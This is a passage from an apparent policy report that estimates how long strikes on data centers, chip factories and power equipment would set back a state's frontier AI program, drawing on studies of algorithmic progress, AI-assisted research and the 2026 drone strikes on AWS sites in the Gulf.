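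The compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen by about 9× a year. Growing compute cannot explain this, because the comparison holds capability fixed, so better data, better methods or distillation must have caused it. Ho notes that capabilities also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation for that improvement. A struck country could keep improving its data with its remaining chips, though generating synthetic data also takes compute.

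Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress. They measure an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in skilled human working time. Task length and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in their model implies that growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute. If compute grows only as fast as OpenAI has projected, they forecast that models will reliably complete month-long tasks seven years later than the past trend suggests. Much could therefore depend on the link between compute and algorithms, but that link is an assumption. Compute and capability rose together throughout the period, so the data from this period can't show what would happen to one without the other.

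### What this means for a surviving cluster

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with little compute much less than those with a lot. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips.

A frontier program that had lost most of its chips would still have far more compute than that. In the 100,000-chip example, one chip performs 10¹⁶ useful operations in 25 seconds. The 10,000 surviving chips perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than 2,000 times the compute of the typical 2023 model in the study. The state would therefore still get most of the benefit of methods that work best at large scale. The need for scale is a bigger problem for someone training on a few dozen hidden chips than for a state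 that has kept a tenth of a very large cluster.

Losing compute would mainly make it harder for a state to discover better algorithms, because some methods show their value only in large runs and others only appear to work in small ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Epoch AI says that training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important for models the size of GPT-4. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small. A state with a tenth of its chips left could still run tests large enough to catch many such errors, but it could run fewer of them, and each would delay its main project.

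*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme version of the problem, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. If compute stops growing, capability cannot exceed *T*², however much the algorithms improve.

But the same paper also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more compute. A long shortage would give them reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. This is plausible but untested. Changing the direction of research also takes time, so a country hoping to recover in a year or two would benefit less than one under a permanent embargo.

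### How much compute it takes to find a new method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that most past discoveries needed much less compute than the clusters that train frontier models provide. If discoveries needed clusters that large, a strike would nearly end them. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP used to train every model in the original publication's experiments. He also recorded how many operations per second the researchers' hardware could perform, since some methods need many chips for only a short time.

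The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, on one machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a training run's memory among many chips, took negligible FLOP but needed hardware equal to about 50 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s. Like ZeRO, a quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, often because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model.

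Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute limit. About half would have been possible with total compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The share was also about half with a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The compute needed for an innovation is rising, however. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the FLOP used in experiments grew by about 2.5× a year, and the capacity of the hardware used grew by about 2.1×. Chips became only about 1.3× more cost-effective each year, which is too little to explain the increase. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP on the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The 10,000 surviving chips in the example could do that much work in about three days, so the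 state could still make many individual discoveries that need a typical amount of compute, provided it knew which ideas to test.

A country usually would not know in advance which experiments would work, and the largest gap in Barnett's estimates is that they cover only the experiments researchers published. They leave out failed ideas, early exploration and much of the later testing at large scale, as well as post-training and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI and Google. The figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on what they needed, because people with fewer chips would stop unpromising experiments sooner and run smaller ones.

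Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, but Gundlach and colleagues find that one of them, the Transformer, accounts for most of the gains. That example favors the struck country, since the Transformer took little compute to discover and already outperformed the LSTM in small experiments. The next major idea may be harder to recognize.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent advances, which save a similar share of compute in small and large training runs, from compute-dependent advances, which do little or even cause harm in small runs but save a lot of compute in larger ones. They first estimated each method's gain from published results. They then added the methods one at a time to small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured how quickly each version reached the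 accuracy of the unmodified model. A gain below 1 means that the method wasted compute.

| Method | Classification | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20× to 50× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the model for each word) | Dependent | 7× to 11× | Not tested | Not tested |
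| Sparse attention (relates each word to only some earlier words) | Dependent | 4.8× to 7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | About 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary embeddings (represent word order) | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization (steadies the signals inside the model) | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | Independent | About 1×, but runs 2 to 4 times faster | 1.06× | 1.00× |
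| The three independent methods together | Independent | Not estimated | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving if the supply of compute froze, but that the most valuable advances have tended to depend on compute. The published results support both points better than the experiments do. Neither of the compute-dependent methods beat the unmodified model at either size, so the tests show that these methods stop doing harm as models grow, not that they start to help. The combined gain from the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with calling them independent of compute. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the group stopped training them long before they had finished improving.

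The studies also disagree about individual methods. Sanderson and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as compute-dependent and put it at 7× to 11×, while Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2×. The higher end of the 7× to 11× range comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with a Llama model that differed in many other ways. Since researchers disagree about how even a well-known method behaves at scale, a state with few chips to spare would find it hard to predict how a new one will behave.

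### Known ideas and ideas from abroad

A strike does not destroy what researchers already know. Every large developer has a backlog of methods that it discovered too late for its last model or has not yet combined with others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that efficiency varies a lot even among models from the same developer, which may mean that developers could save compute by improving their designs. Using a known method still requires some testing, but much less than finding it did. No study measures the size of this backlog, and a country can gain from each idea in it only once.

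Foreign research would remain a source of improvements for longer. DeepSeek itself developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and he suspects that even this overstates its share, because developers tend to cite their own work. A country that lost its clusters could still read the papers and download the models that contain such innovations, while researchers in other countries paid for the experiments.

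*Is there "Secret Sauce"* also gives reasons to expect less help from algorithmic progress abroad. It estimates that methods shared across the field improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period it studied, but that the compute individual developers needed for the same capability differed by a factor of up to 61. Much of the best developers' advantage therefore seems to be private. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that developers with little compute may progress more slowly if frontier companies keep their innovations secret, or if the innovations work only with a particular company's models and hardware. It expects these developers to catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared, but a struck country may not have enough time for that.

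The country could get some of the private methods through espionage. Stolen code is most useful to a state with similar chips and engineers who understand it, and a state that had been at the frontier would probably still have the engineers. A larger difficulty is that published methods help most below the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000×, while advances at the frontier came mainly from more compute. Foreign ideas would therefore mainly help the country catch up.

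### Could AI researchers make up for the lost chips?

AI models now help find better algorithms. A country could keep this help after a strike on its data centers if a copy of a model's parameters survived. It could run many instances of the model as AI researchers on its remaining chips, each writing code, proposing changes to training and analyzing results. If they made training more efficient, the same chips could train a better AI researcher, which could find further efficiency gains.

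AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Suppose research output equals √(*N* × *E*), where *N* is the number of researchers, human or AI, and *E* is the number of chips available for experiments. If *E* falls to a tenth, output falls to 32 percent of its earlier level, and ten times as many researchers would restore it. But if each project needs a fixed number of chips, output falls to 10 percent and extra researchers add nothing. It is unknown which case is closer to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

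The paper also cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently finds these systems worth the chips, although their share may still be small, since the figure doesn't include a starting level. After a strike, any chips used to run such systems would be unavailable for experiments.

Anthropic has published several measures of how much its Claude models speed up its work. It reports that its engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as before. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. In a survey for the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold,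 which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers very likely an overestimate. Human review of code is now the company's bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

None of these figures measures how much faster the company finds better algorithms. If experiments take 40 percent of a research project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project becomes only 2.5 times faster. After a strike, experiments would take a larger share of the time, so the same AI tools would speed up research less. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a scenario in which shortages of energy and chips stall progress. The company thinks this is unlikely because it has seen no slowdown so far, but an attacker would be trying to cause such a shortage.

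AI could also choose experiments better, so that fewer are needed. In a comparison published by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. A state with few chips gains more from avoiding failed experiments than from writing code faster. However, Anthropic sells the model, and the comparison covers individual decisions rather than whole research programs.

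### Whether automated research could sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers, asks whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in staff or compute. In its simplest calibration, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort, which the authors put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
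- how much research effort rises with each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method;
- how much the index responds to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

The condition is met if one more point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Even if the claimed fourfold productivity gain is correct, it comes to only about 9 percent per point. The paper therefore suggests that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself, although the effect appears to be getting stronger.

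The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 10× a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still triples, the first number rises from 1 to about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent a point, and the same 9 percent would exceed it. Ho does not draw that conclusion. He argues in his Epoch AI review that such calculations credit research effort with gains that came from larger training runs. He also expects, though not with certainty, that compute shortages will prevent a runaway acceleration.

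Tadepalli gets a more favorable result from a different model, in which AI must both take over more research tasks and become more efficient to run. For each requirement, he estimates a rate of return, which is the number of times the relevant quantity doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates on its own only if both returns are above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and the 95 percent interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of his simulations. It never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it accelerated in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

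Tadepalli's condition for acceleration does not depend on the number of chips. In his model, destroying most of a country's chips would slow its AI researchers at first but would not change whether their progress eventually became self-sustaining. However, he deliberately leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a strike would make scarce. The model is best read as showing what the surviving chips could achieve if thinking were the only bottleneck.

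Some direct evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Almost any country could keep that much hardware after a strike. METR (2026) reported that by April, AI agents had contributed four of the recent improvements. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each additional 1 percent improvement takes about $2,500 of human labor. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while people continued to find improvements. The agents' results come from a single run.

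Newer models may keep finding improvements for longer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the contest focused on the optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters. The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, lasted almost nine days, continued to improve after the first 24 hours, and closed 81.7 percent of the gap that Prime Intellect measures. The next-best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 53.6 percent. Prime Intellect is an AI company reporting its own results, and the task has quick tests and a clear score. Finding a method that works only in very large models would be much harder to automate on the same eight chips.

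The effect of a strike therefore depends on whether the rival already has an AI that can do AI research well. Without one, the surviving chips can support only the rival's human staff and weaker tools. A rival that has one may keep a copy through the strike and use it to look for ways to manage with less compute. An attacker who waits for clear proof that AI research has been automated may strike only after chips have become less of a constraint on the rival.

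## How long would losing compute set a project back?

If a state loses nine-tenths of its chips just before a 90-day training run, it might finish the run anywhere from 3 months to more than 2 years late. The delay depends mainly on whether new chips arrive. Better algorithms shorten the delay in every case, but they save the most time when supply is cut off. The formulas and figures below are this report's own calculations, based on the 100,000-chip example and published rates at which compute requirements fall.

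### If no new chips arrive

Let *f* be the share of compute destroyed, *t* the number of years the planned run would take on the full cluster, and *a* the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The surviving chips would take *t*/(1 − *f*) years to do the planned work. If 90% of the compute were destroyed, a three-month run would take 2.5 years.

If the state first waits *w* years for better methods, the work shrinks by a factor of *a*^*w*, and it finishes after

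*T* = *w* + (*t*/(1 − *f*)) · *a*^(−*w*)

years, counting both the wait and the run. Waiting pays at first. At 6× a year, the first month of waiting shortens a 30-month run by about four months. The gain shrinks as the run gets shorter, and the best time to start is when another month of waiting would save exactly a month of training. Setting the derivative of *T* with respect to *w* to zero gives a remaining run of 1/ln(*a*) years, whatever *f* and *t* are. At 6× a year the state waits 10 months, trains for just under 7, and finishes about 14 months later than planned. In general:

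setback = (1 + ln(*t* · ln(*a*)/(1 − *f*)))/ln(*a*) − *t*

This holds only if the surviving chips would need more than 1/ln(*a*) years to finish the work with the methods available on the day of the strike. Otherwise the state should start immediately, and the setback is *t*/(1 − *f*) − *t*. In the example, waiting helps if compute requirements fall by more than about 1.5× a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Setback if 50% of chips are lost | If 90% are lost | If 99% are lost |
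|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 27 months | 297 months |
| 3× | 3 months | 19 months | 44 months |
| 6× | 3 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| 16× | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60× | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

Algorithmic progress makes almost no difference when half the chips survive, because the state can train for twice as long. It matters far more after heavier losses. Without progress, destroying 99 percent of the chips instead of 90 percent makes the setback 11 times as long. If compute requirements fall 6× a year, the same extra destruction doubles the setback, because each further tenfold cut in surviving chips adds only the time that requirements take to fall tenfold, about 15 months. Progress therefore reduces the extra delay an attacker gains by destroying the last chips.

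*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derives a result similar to 1/ln(*a*) for when a developer with a fixed deadline should start training. Starting early gives more training time, while starting late gives better hardware and methods. The best run lasts 1/*g* years, where *g* is the combined yearly growth rate of whatever improves with waiting. Counting only cheaper hardware, that is 3.6 years. Adding algorithmic progress cuts it to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets as well cuts it to 6.5 months. The paper's rate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition and was low, at 44-fold in seven years. Using growth rates of 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware, Epoch AI later estimated the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months, with an interval of 6 to 14 months.

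The developer wants the most compute by a given date, and the struck state wants to finish a given amount of work as early as possible, but both must decide how long to wait before training. A state with no new chips gains nothing from better hardware, so it has less reason to wait. If compute requirements fall 3× a year, its best run lasts 11 months, compared with 8.6 months when hardware also improves.

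Real developers may not behave this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* tests the model against actual runs and disputes it. According to a reply to that test, developers do mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the disadvantages of a late release, but about a year should still be a rough upper limit. The more practical worry for a struck state is that a run lasting most of a year might not work at all. Sevilla and colleagues mention that when Meta trained its OPT model, it could not keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than a day or two without a failure. A small surviving cluster would have fewer parts that could fail, but also fewer spares to replace them.

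Some of the formula's other assumptions lengthen the estimated setback. It assumes that a run uses only the methods available on the day it starts. If engineers could apply every new method to a run already under way, the setback at 3× a year would fall from 19 months to about a year. Sevilla and colleagues think the training recipe is more or less fixed at the start, so the true figure is probably closer to 19 months. The formula also assumes that the surviving chips sit idle during the wait, but in practice the state would use them for experiments.

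That would help algorithms keep improving, though perhaps more slowly than before. If losing compute doubled the time it takes for compute requirements to fall by any given factor, the 6× rate would become about 2.4× and the setback would grow from 14 months to 21.

The setback also depends on when the strike happens and whether a saved copy of the model survives. Developers regularly save copies during training, and Sevilla and colleagues note that they can resume from one on different hardware. If a strike on the last day of the run destroyed every copy, the state would also lose the three months of training, for a total setback of nearly 17 months at 6× a year. If a copy from the day before survived in another building, the remaining chips could finish the training run in about ten days. To cause the longest delay, an attacker has to destroy the backups too, and a copy of a model's parameters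 is much easier to hide than a cluster.

### If planned deliveries continue

Most large AI projects have more chips on order than they have installed a year earlier. A strike does not cancel those orders. Let *g* now be the factor by which the state planned to grow its compute each year, and count its compute before the strike as 1. After *d* years it has *g*^*d* − *f*, and it regains its old effective compute when

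(*g*^*d* − *f*) · *a*^*d* = 1

From then on it can do the planned run in 90 days, so *d* is also the setback, though *d* slightly overestimates it because chips keep arriving during the run.

A plausible value for *g* is 2.5. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's spending in 2024 and 2025 that the company's stock of compute grew about 2.2× a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. At 2.5× a year and with no algorithmic progress, the state takes 8.4 months to regain what it lost, because its normal expansion takes that long to add nine-tenths of a cluster.

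| Yearly fall in compute needed | No new chips | Deliveries on schedule | All deliveries a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 months | 8.4 months | 20 months |
| 3× | 19 months | 5.4 months | 14 months |
| 6× | 14 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 3.7 months | 10 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 3.0 months | 7 months |

Chip deliveries alone cut the setback from 27 months to 8.4. Adding algorithmic progress of 6× a year saves only 4 more months, although the same progress saves 13 months when no chips arrive. If the chip stock grows by only 1.5× a year, as it might under a leaky embargo, the setback is 19 months without algorithmic progress and 7 months with progress of 6× a year. Algorithmic progress is therefore most useful to a state with poor access to chips. When a state has good access, new chips shorten the setback more than algorithmic progress does, so an attacker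 estimating the delay should look first at the state's chip orders.

The last column shows the effect of every delivery arriving a year late, perhaps because new buildings are not ready. If compute requirements fall by 6× a year or faster, this sets the project back about as much as a permanent embargo would, because better methods have nearly made up for the loss by the time the chips arrive. An attacker who can delay deliveries by a year would therefore gain little *for this one run* by delaying them longer.

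A permanent embargo harms a project much more if it needs to run many copies of its finished model. If the compute needed to run models falls at Tadepalli's central rate, regaining the old capacity takes 30 months without new chips, but only about 6 months if chip deliveries continue on schedule.

New chips also restore the state's position relative to others, which shared algorithmic progress cannot do. If deliveries continue, the state has 64 percent of its planned compute after one year and 86 percent after two. Without deliveries, it still has a tenth of its original cluster after a year, while a competitor that started with the same compute and grew 2.5× a year has 25 times as much.

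### How long replacement takes

The second calculation assumes that a data center is ready to house the new chips. A cluster the size of the one in the example is large but no longer exceptional. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI switched on the first phase of its data center in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months. The site received its first chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s by December. The fastest build was xAI's Colossus cluster of more than 100,000 chips, which Epoch AI notes was completed in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years.

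Most projects take longer than either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate from data on completed and announced projects that a 100-megawatt data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These estimates leave out early planning and land permits. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over one year to 3.6 years for the very large sites that Epoch AI tracks.

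Whether a new cluster would come in time depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the state has to choose between training on its surviving chips and waiting for a complete rebuilt cluster. If algorithms improve 3× a year, waiting lets it finish sooner only if rebuilding takes less than about 22 months. At 6× a year, the limit falls to about 16 months. A project as fast as Abilene would be quick enough in both cases, but an average American project would be too slow in either. With fast algorithmic progress and ordinary construction times, a state would reach its old target on surviving hardware before the new buildings opened.

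A strike seldom destroys everything a data center needs, and some parts take much longer to replace than others. The replacement times in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, except the range for transformers, which comes from Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*.

| What the state has lost | Typical time to replace it |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
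| A data center for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Large power transformers | 2 to 4 years |
| A large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| A cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

If the building and its power supply survive, perhaps because saboteurs ruined only the chips, the state might recover in about half a year. In its satellite tracking, Epoch AI assumes that developers need 150 days after the roof is finished to install the racks and network and get the data center working. That work could overlap with the wait for chips. A state that can still buy chips would not have trouble finding them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced one to two million H100s in 2024, so the 90,000 destroyed in the example are 5 to 9 percent of one year's output of that model alone.

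A state that cannot buy chips abroad must wait much longer. New machines for an existing factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the whole upgrade takes about two years. Domestic production helps if it is already running, but a state that began the upgrade only after the strike would get its first extra chips too late to shorten the setback at rates of 3× or more.

An attack on the power supply would delay a project for years only if the state had no other electricity to give it, which is unlikely for a great power that treats the project as a national priority. Transformers take longer to replace than chips, and Electrical Contractor reports that a new grid connection in the United States now takes four years or more, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. But a site that has lost its transformers usually keeps its right to a grid connection. The state could also bring in generators or move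 the chips to any building with spare power, including a half-finished data center.

Rebuilding during a war may take longer than peacetime build times suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect war in the Gulf to make it harder to attract grid engineers and construction managers and to bring materials through damaged or disrupted ports. They model delays of six months for a short war and a year for a long one, but stress that good data are scarce. The last column of the earlier table assumes a one-year delay, which nearly triples the setback at 6× a year. But a government at war can overrule planning laws and pay more than a private developer could, and Epoch AI acknowledges that enough political will could shorten construction considerably.

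### Chips the strike did not reach

The calculations so far assume that the training cluster is all the compute the state has, but most AI chips are elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the 13 large American sites it followed held about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide by late 2025. By September 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's total, so destroying all of them would still leave more than half. An attacker could realistically destroy 90 percent of one project's training cluster, but destroying 90 percent of a large country's compute would require attacking a very large number of sites.

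Many of the other chips answer users' questions, and a government could take them over. Suppose the state in the example has a second 100,000 chips serving customers. If it loses 90,000 training chips and moves half of the second group to training, it has 60,000 chips for the run, which then takes 150 days instead of 90. The setback is two months, even without new hardware or better algorithms. Epoch AI has suggested that leading companies could keep expanding their training runs by 5× a year for another year or two by shifting a larger share of their existing compute to training, so there appears to be plenty to reassign.

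The real gain would be smaller than this suggests. Chips that serve customers are spread over many buildings, so using them for one run means distributed training, and some of the chips lack fast connections. The state would also have to shut down services that companies, and perhaps its own armed forces, rely on. A government might accept this disruption for a project it considers decisive, but it would affect the whole economy and grow with the length of the run.

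Renting chips abroad would replace much less. Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies rent out hundreds to a few thousand chips at short notice, enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. The planned run in the example needs 300 times as much compute.

### The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf

The first real evidence about attacks on large data centers comes from the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and another drone landed close to a third in Bahrain and damaged it. According to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center.

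Much of the damage was indirect. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from fighting the fires. The sites' guards, fences and cameras protect against intruders but not drones, so a few cheap weapons could shut down buildings that cost far more.

AWS repeatedly underestimated how long recovery would take. On the first day, it expected to restore connections at one site within several hours (404 Media, *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). Two days later, it warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). After two months, it told customers to expect several more months of disruption (Heise, *After drone attack*).

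*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS gave up on restoring anything stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. (A zone is one or more data centers, separate enough from the other zones that one accident should not disable them all.) AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised an update on that region "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

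Six months of downtime is already longer than the 4.5-month setback calculated for a state with deliveries on schedule and progress of 6× a year. The delay suggests physical repair during a war can be slow even for one of the richest companies in the world. But AWS had less reason to hurry than a state trying to save its main AI project, because it could send customers elsewhere, the fighting continued, and any rebuilt site might be hit again. The struck sites were also general cloud facilities, and AWS's statements describe lost data and services, not destroyed AI chips, so the repair times are a better guide to restoring buildings and power than to restoring a frontier training cluster.

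The loss was small for AWS as a whole, which lost only a few sites out of a worldwide network. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, most of it on new infrastructure. In the formula, *f* was therefore tiny and *g* was large. An AI developer with saved models and spare clusters abroad could recover in much the same way, if the countries hosting those clusters let it.

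Bahrain fared worse than the UAE because the damage there spread. AWS designs each region so that the remaining zones can take over when one fails. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, and the whole region went offline. According to Markovic, AWS said the damage exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. A second strike can therefore do more harm than the first. Repeated strikes would also move a project from the case where deliveries continue toward the case where nothing arrives, by destroying new chips on site or frightening off the builders.

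So far, the builders have mostly stayed in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects there had continued without broad stoppages, despite some delays from worldwide shortages and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a campus that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, were due before the end of the year. Some international developers had become more cautious about new commitments. The Gulf states also had a friendly supplier in the United States, which in July let companies in the UAE buy advanced chips without export licenses, something no government would do for a rival whose clusters it had just bombed.

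According to EnterpriseAM, the UAE is considering spreading most of a planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country, though not its first phase. An Oracle executive told The National (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026) that his company is adding sites and is reluctant to say where they all are. Spreading sites out reduces the share of compute that one attack can destroy. Some operators could also keep spare parts. Given the lead times above, spare transformers would save the most time, because transformers take years to replace and a site cannot run without them.

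## What do simulations of strikes on AI compute find?

In a 2026 model of strikes on AI compute, even extensive attacks delay American or Chinese superintelligence by only about one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. The paper concludes that a state willing to keep racing after losing its compute would eventually succeed.

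The author built the model because supporters and critics of MAIM were arguing over whether governments would dare to strike but did not know what a strike would achieve. Unlike the simple setback formulas, the model covers whole countries rather than one training run, and it has algorithms improve more slowly in a country that has lost compute. The author says the work does not represent the views of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

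### How the model works

The model has four steps:

1. The author sets a target, which is the effective compute needed to train a particular kind of AI. The targets correspond to two milestones defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence.
2. A forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean gives the growth of the world's compute. Data from Epoch AI show how much of it each country has and how it is divided among sites.
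3. The AI Futures Project's model of software progress converts compute into better algorithms. More compute means more experiments and more AI researchers at work, so algorithms improve faster.
4. The author removes the compute that a strike would destroy and runs the forecast again. The delay is the difference between the dates at which the country reaches the target with and without the strike.

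A strike therefore leaves the country with fewer chips and also slows its progress in learning to use them better. The simulations vary the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip production, whether the strikes continue, and whether the government gives the surviving chips to one developer.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50 to 90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
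| Minimal, chip production only | The factories that make and package advanced chips | Longest delay nearly ten times as long, but only for early strikes |
| Medium | Existing compute and chip production together | Longest delay not much higher, but later strikes still work |
| Maximal | The same, plus 90% of the new compute that comes online each month | Much longer delay than the other scenarios |

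### Why destroying data centers does so little

In the model, losing 90 percent of existing compute barely delays superintelligence because so much new compute will be built. Each year adds more than the year before, as factories produce more chips and each chip becomes more powerful. If superintelligence is several years away, today's chips are only a small part of what the project will use.

Stopping the production of new chips is more effective. Fewer than about ten factories in the world make the most advanced AI chips or do the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. The author estimates that destroying them would remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if the firms that supply machines and memory chips were undamaged. Hitting TSMC and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, would be enough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also notes that chip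 production and packaging are largely in Taiwan, and predicts that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years.

But an attack on chip production becomes less useful as superintelligence gets closer, because by then the country has installed most of the chips it needs. The author finds that the effect levels off around when governments would first see clear evidence of very powerful AI.

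A simpler calculation shows how the timing of a strike matters. Unlike the model, it holds the pace of algorithmic progress constant. As in the earlier examples, suppose a project's compute grows 2.5× a year and compute requirements fall 6× a year, so its effective compute grows 15× a year. The columns show how far the project is from its target when the attacker strikes.

| What the attacker destroys | Setback if the target is 3 months away | 1 year away | 3 years away |
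|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips | 3.5 months | 1.7 months | About a week |
| 90% of all future deliveries | 1.3 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Both | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| Both, and 90% of the chips that still arrive | 15 months | 17 months | 20 months |

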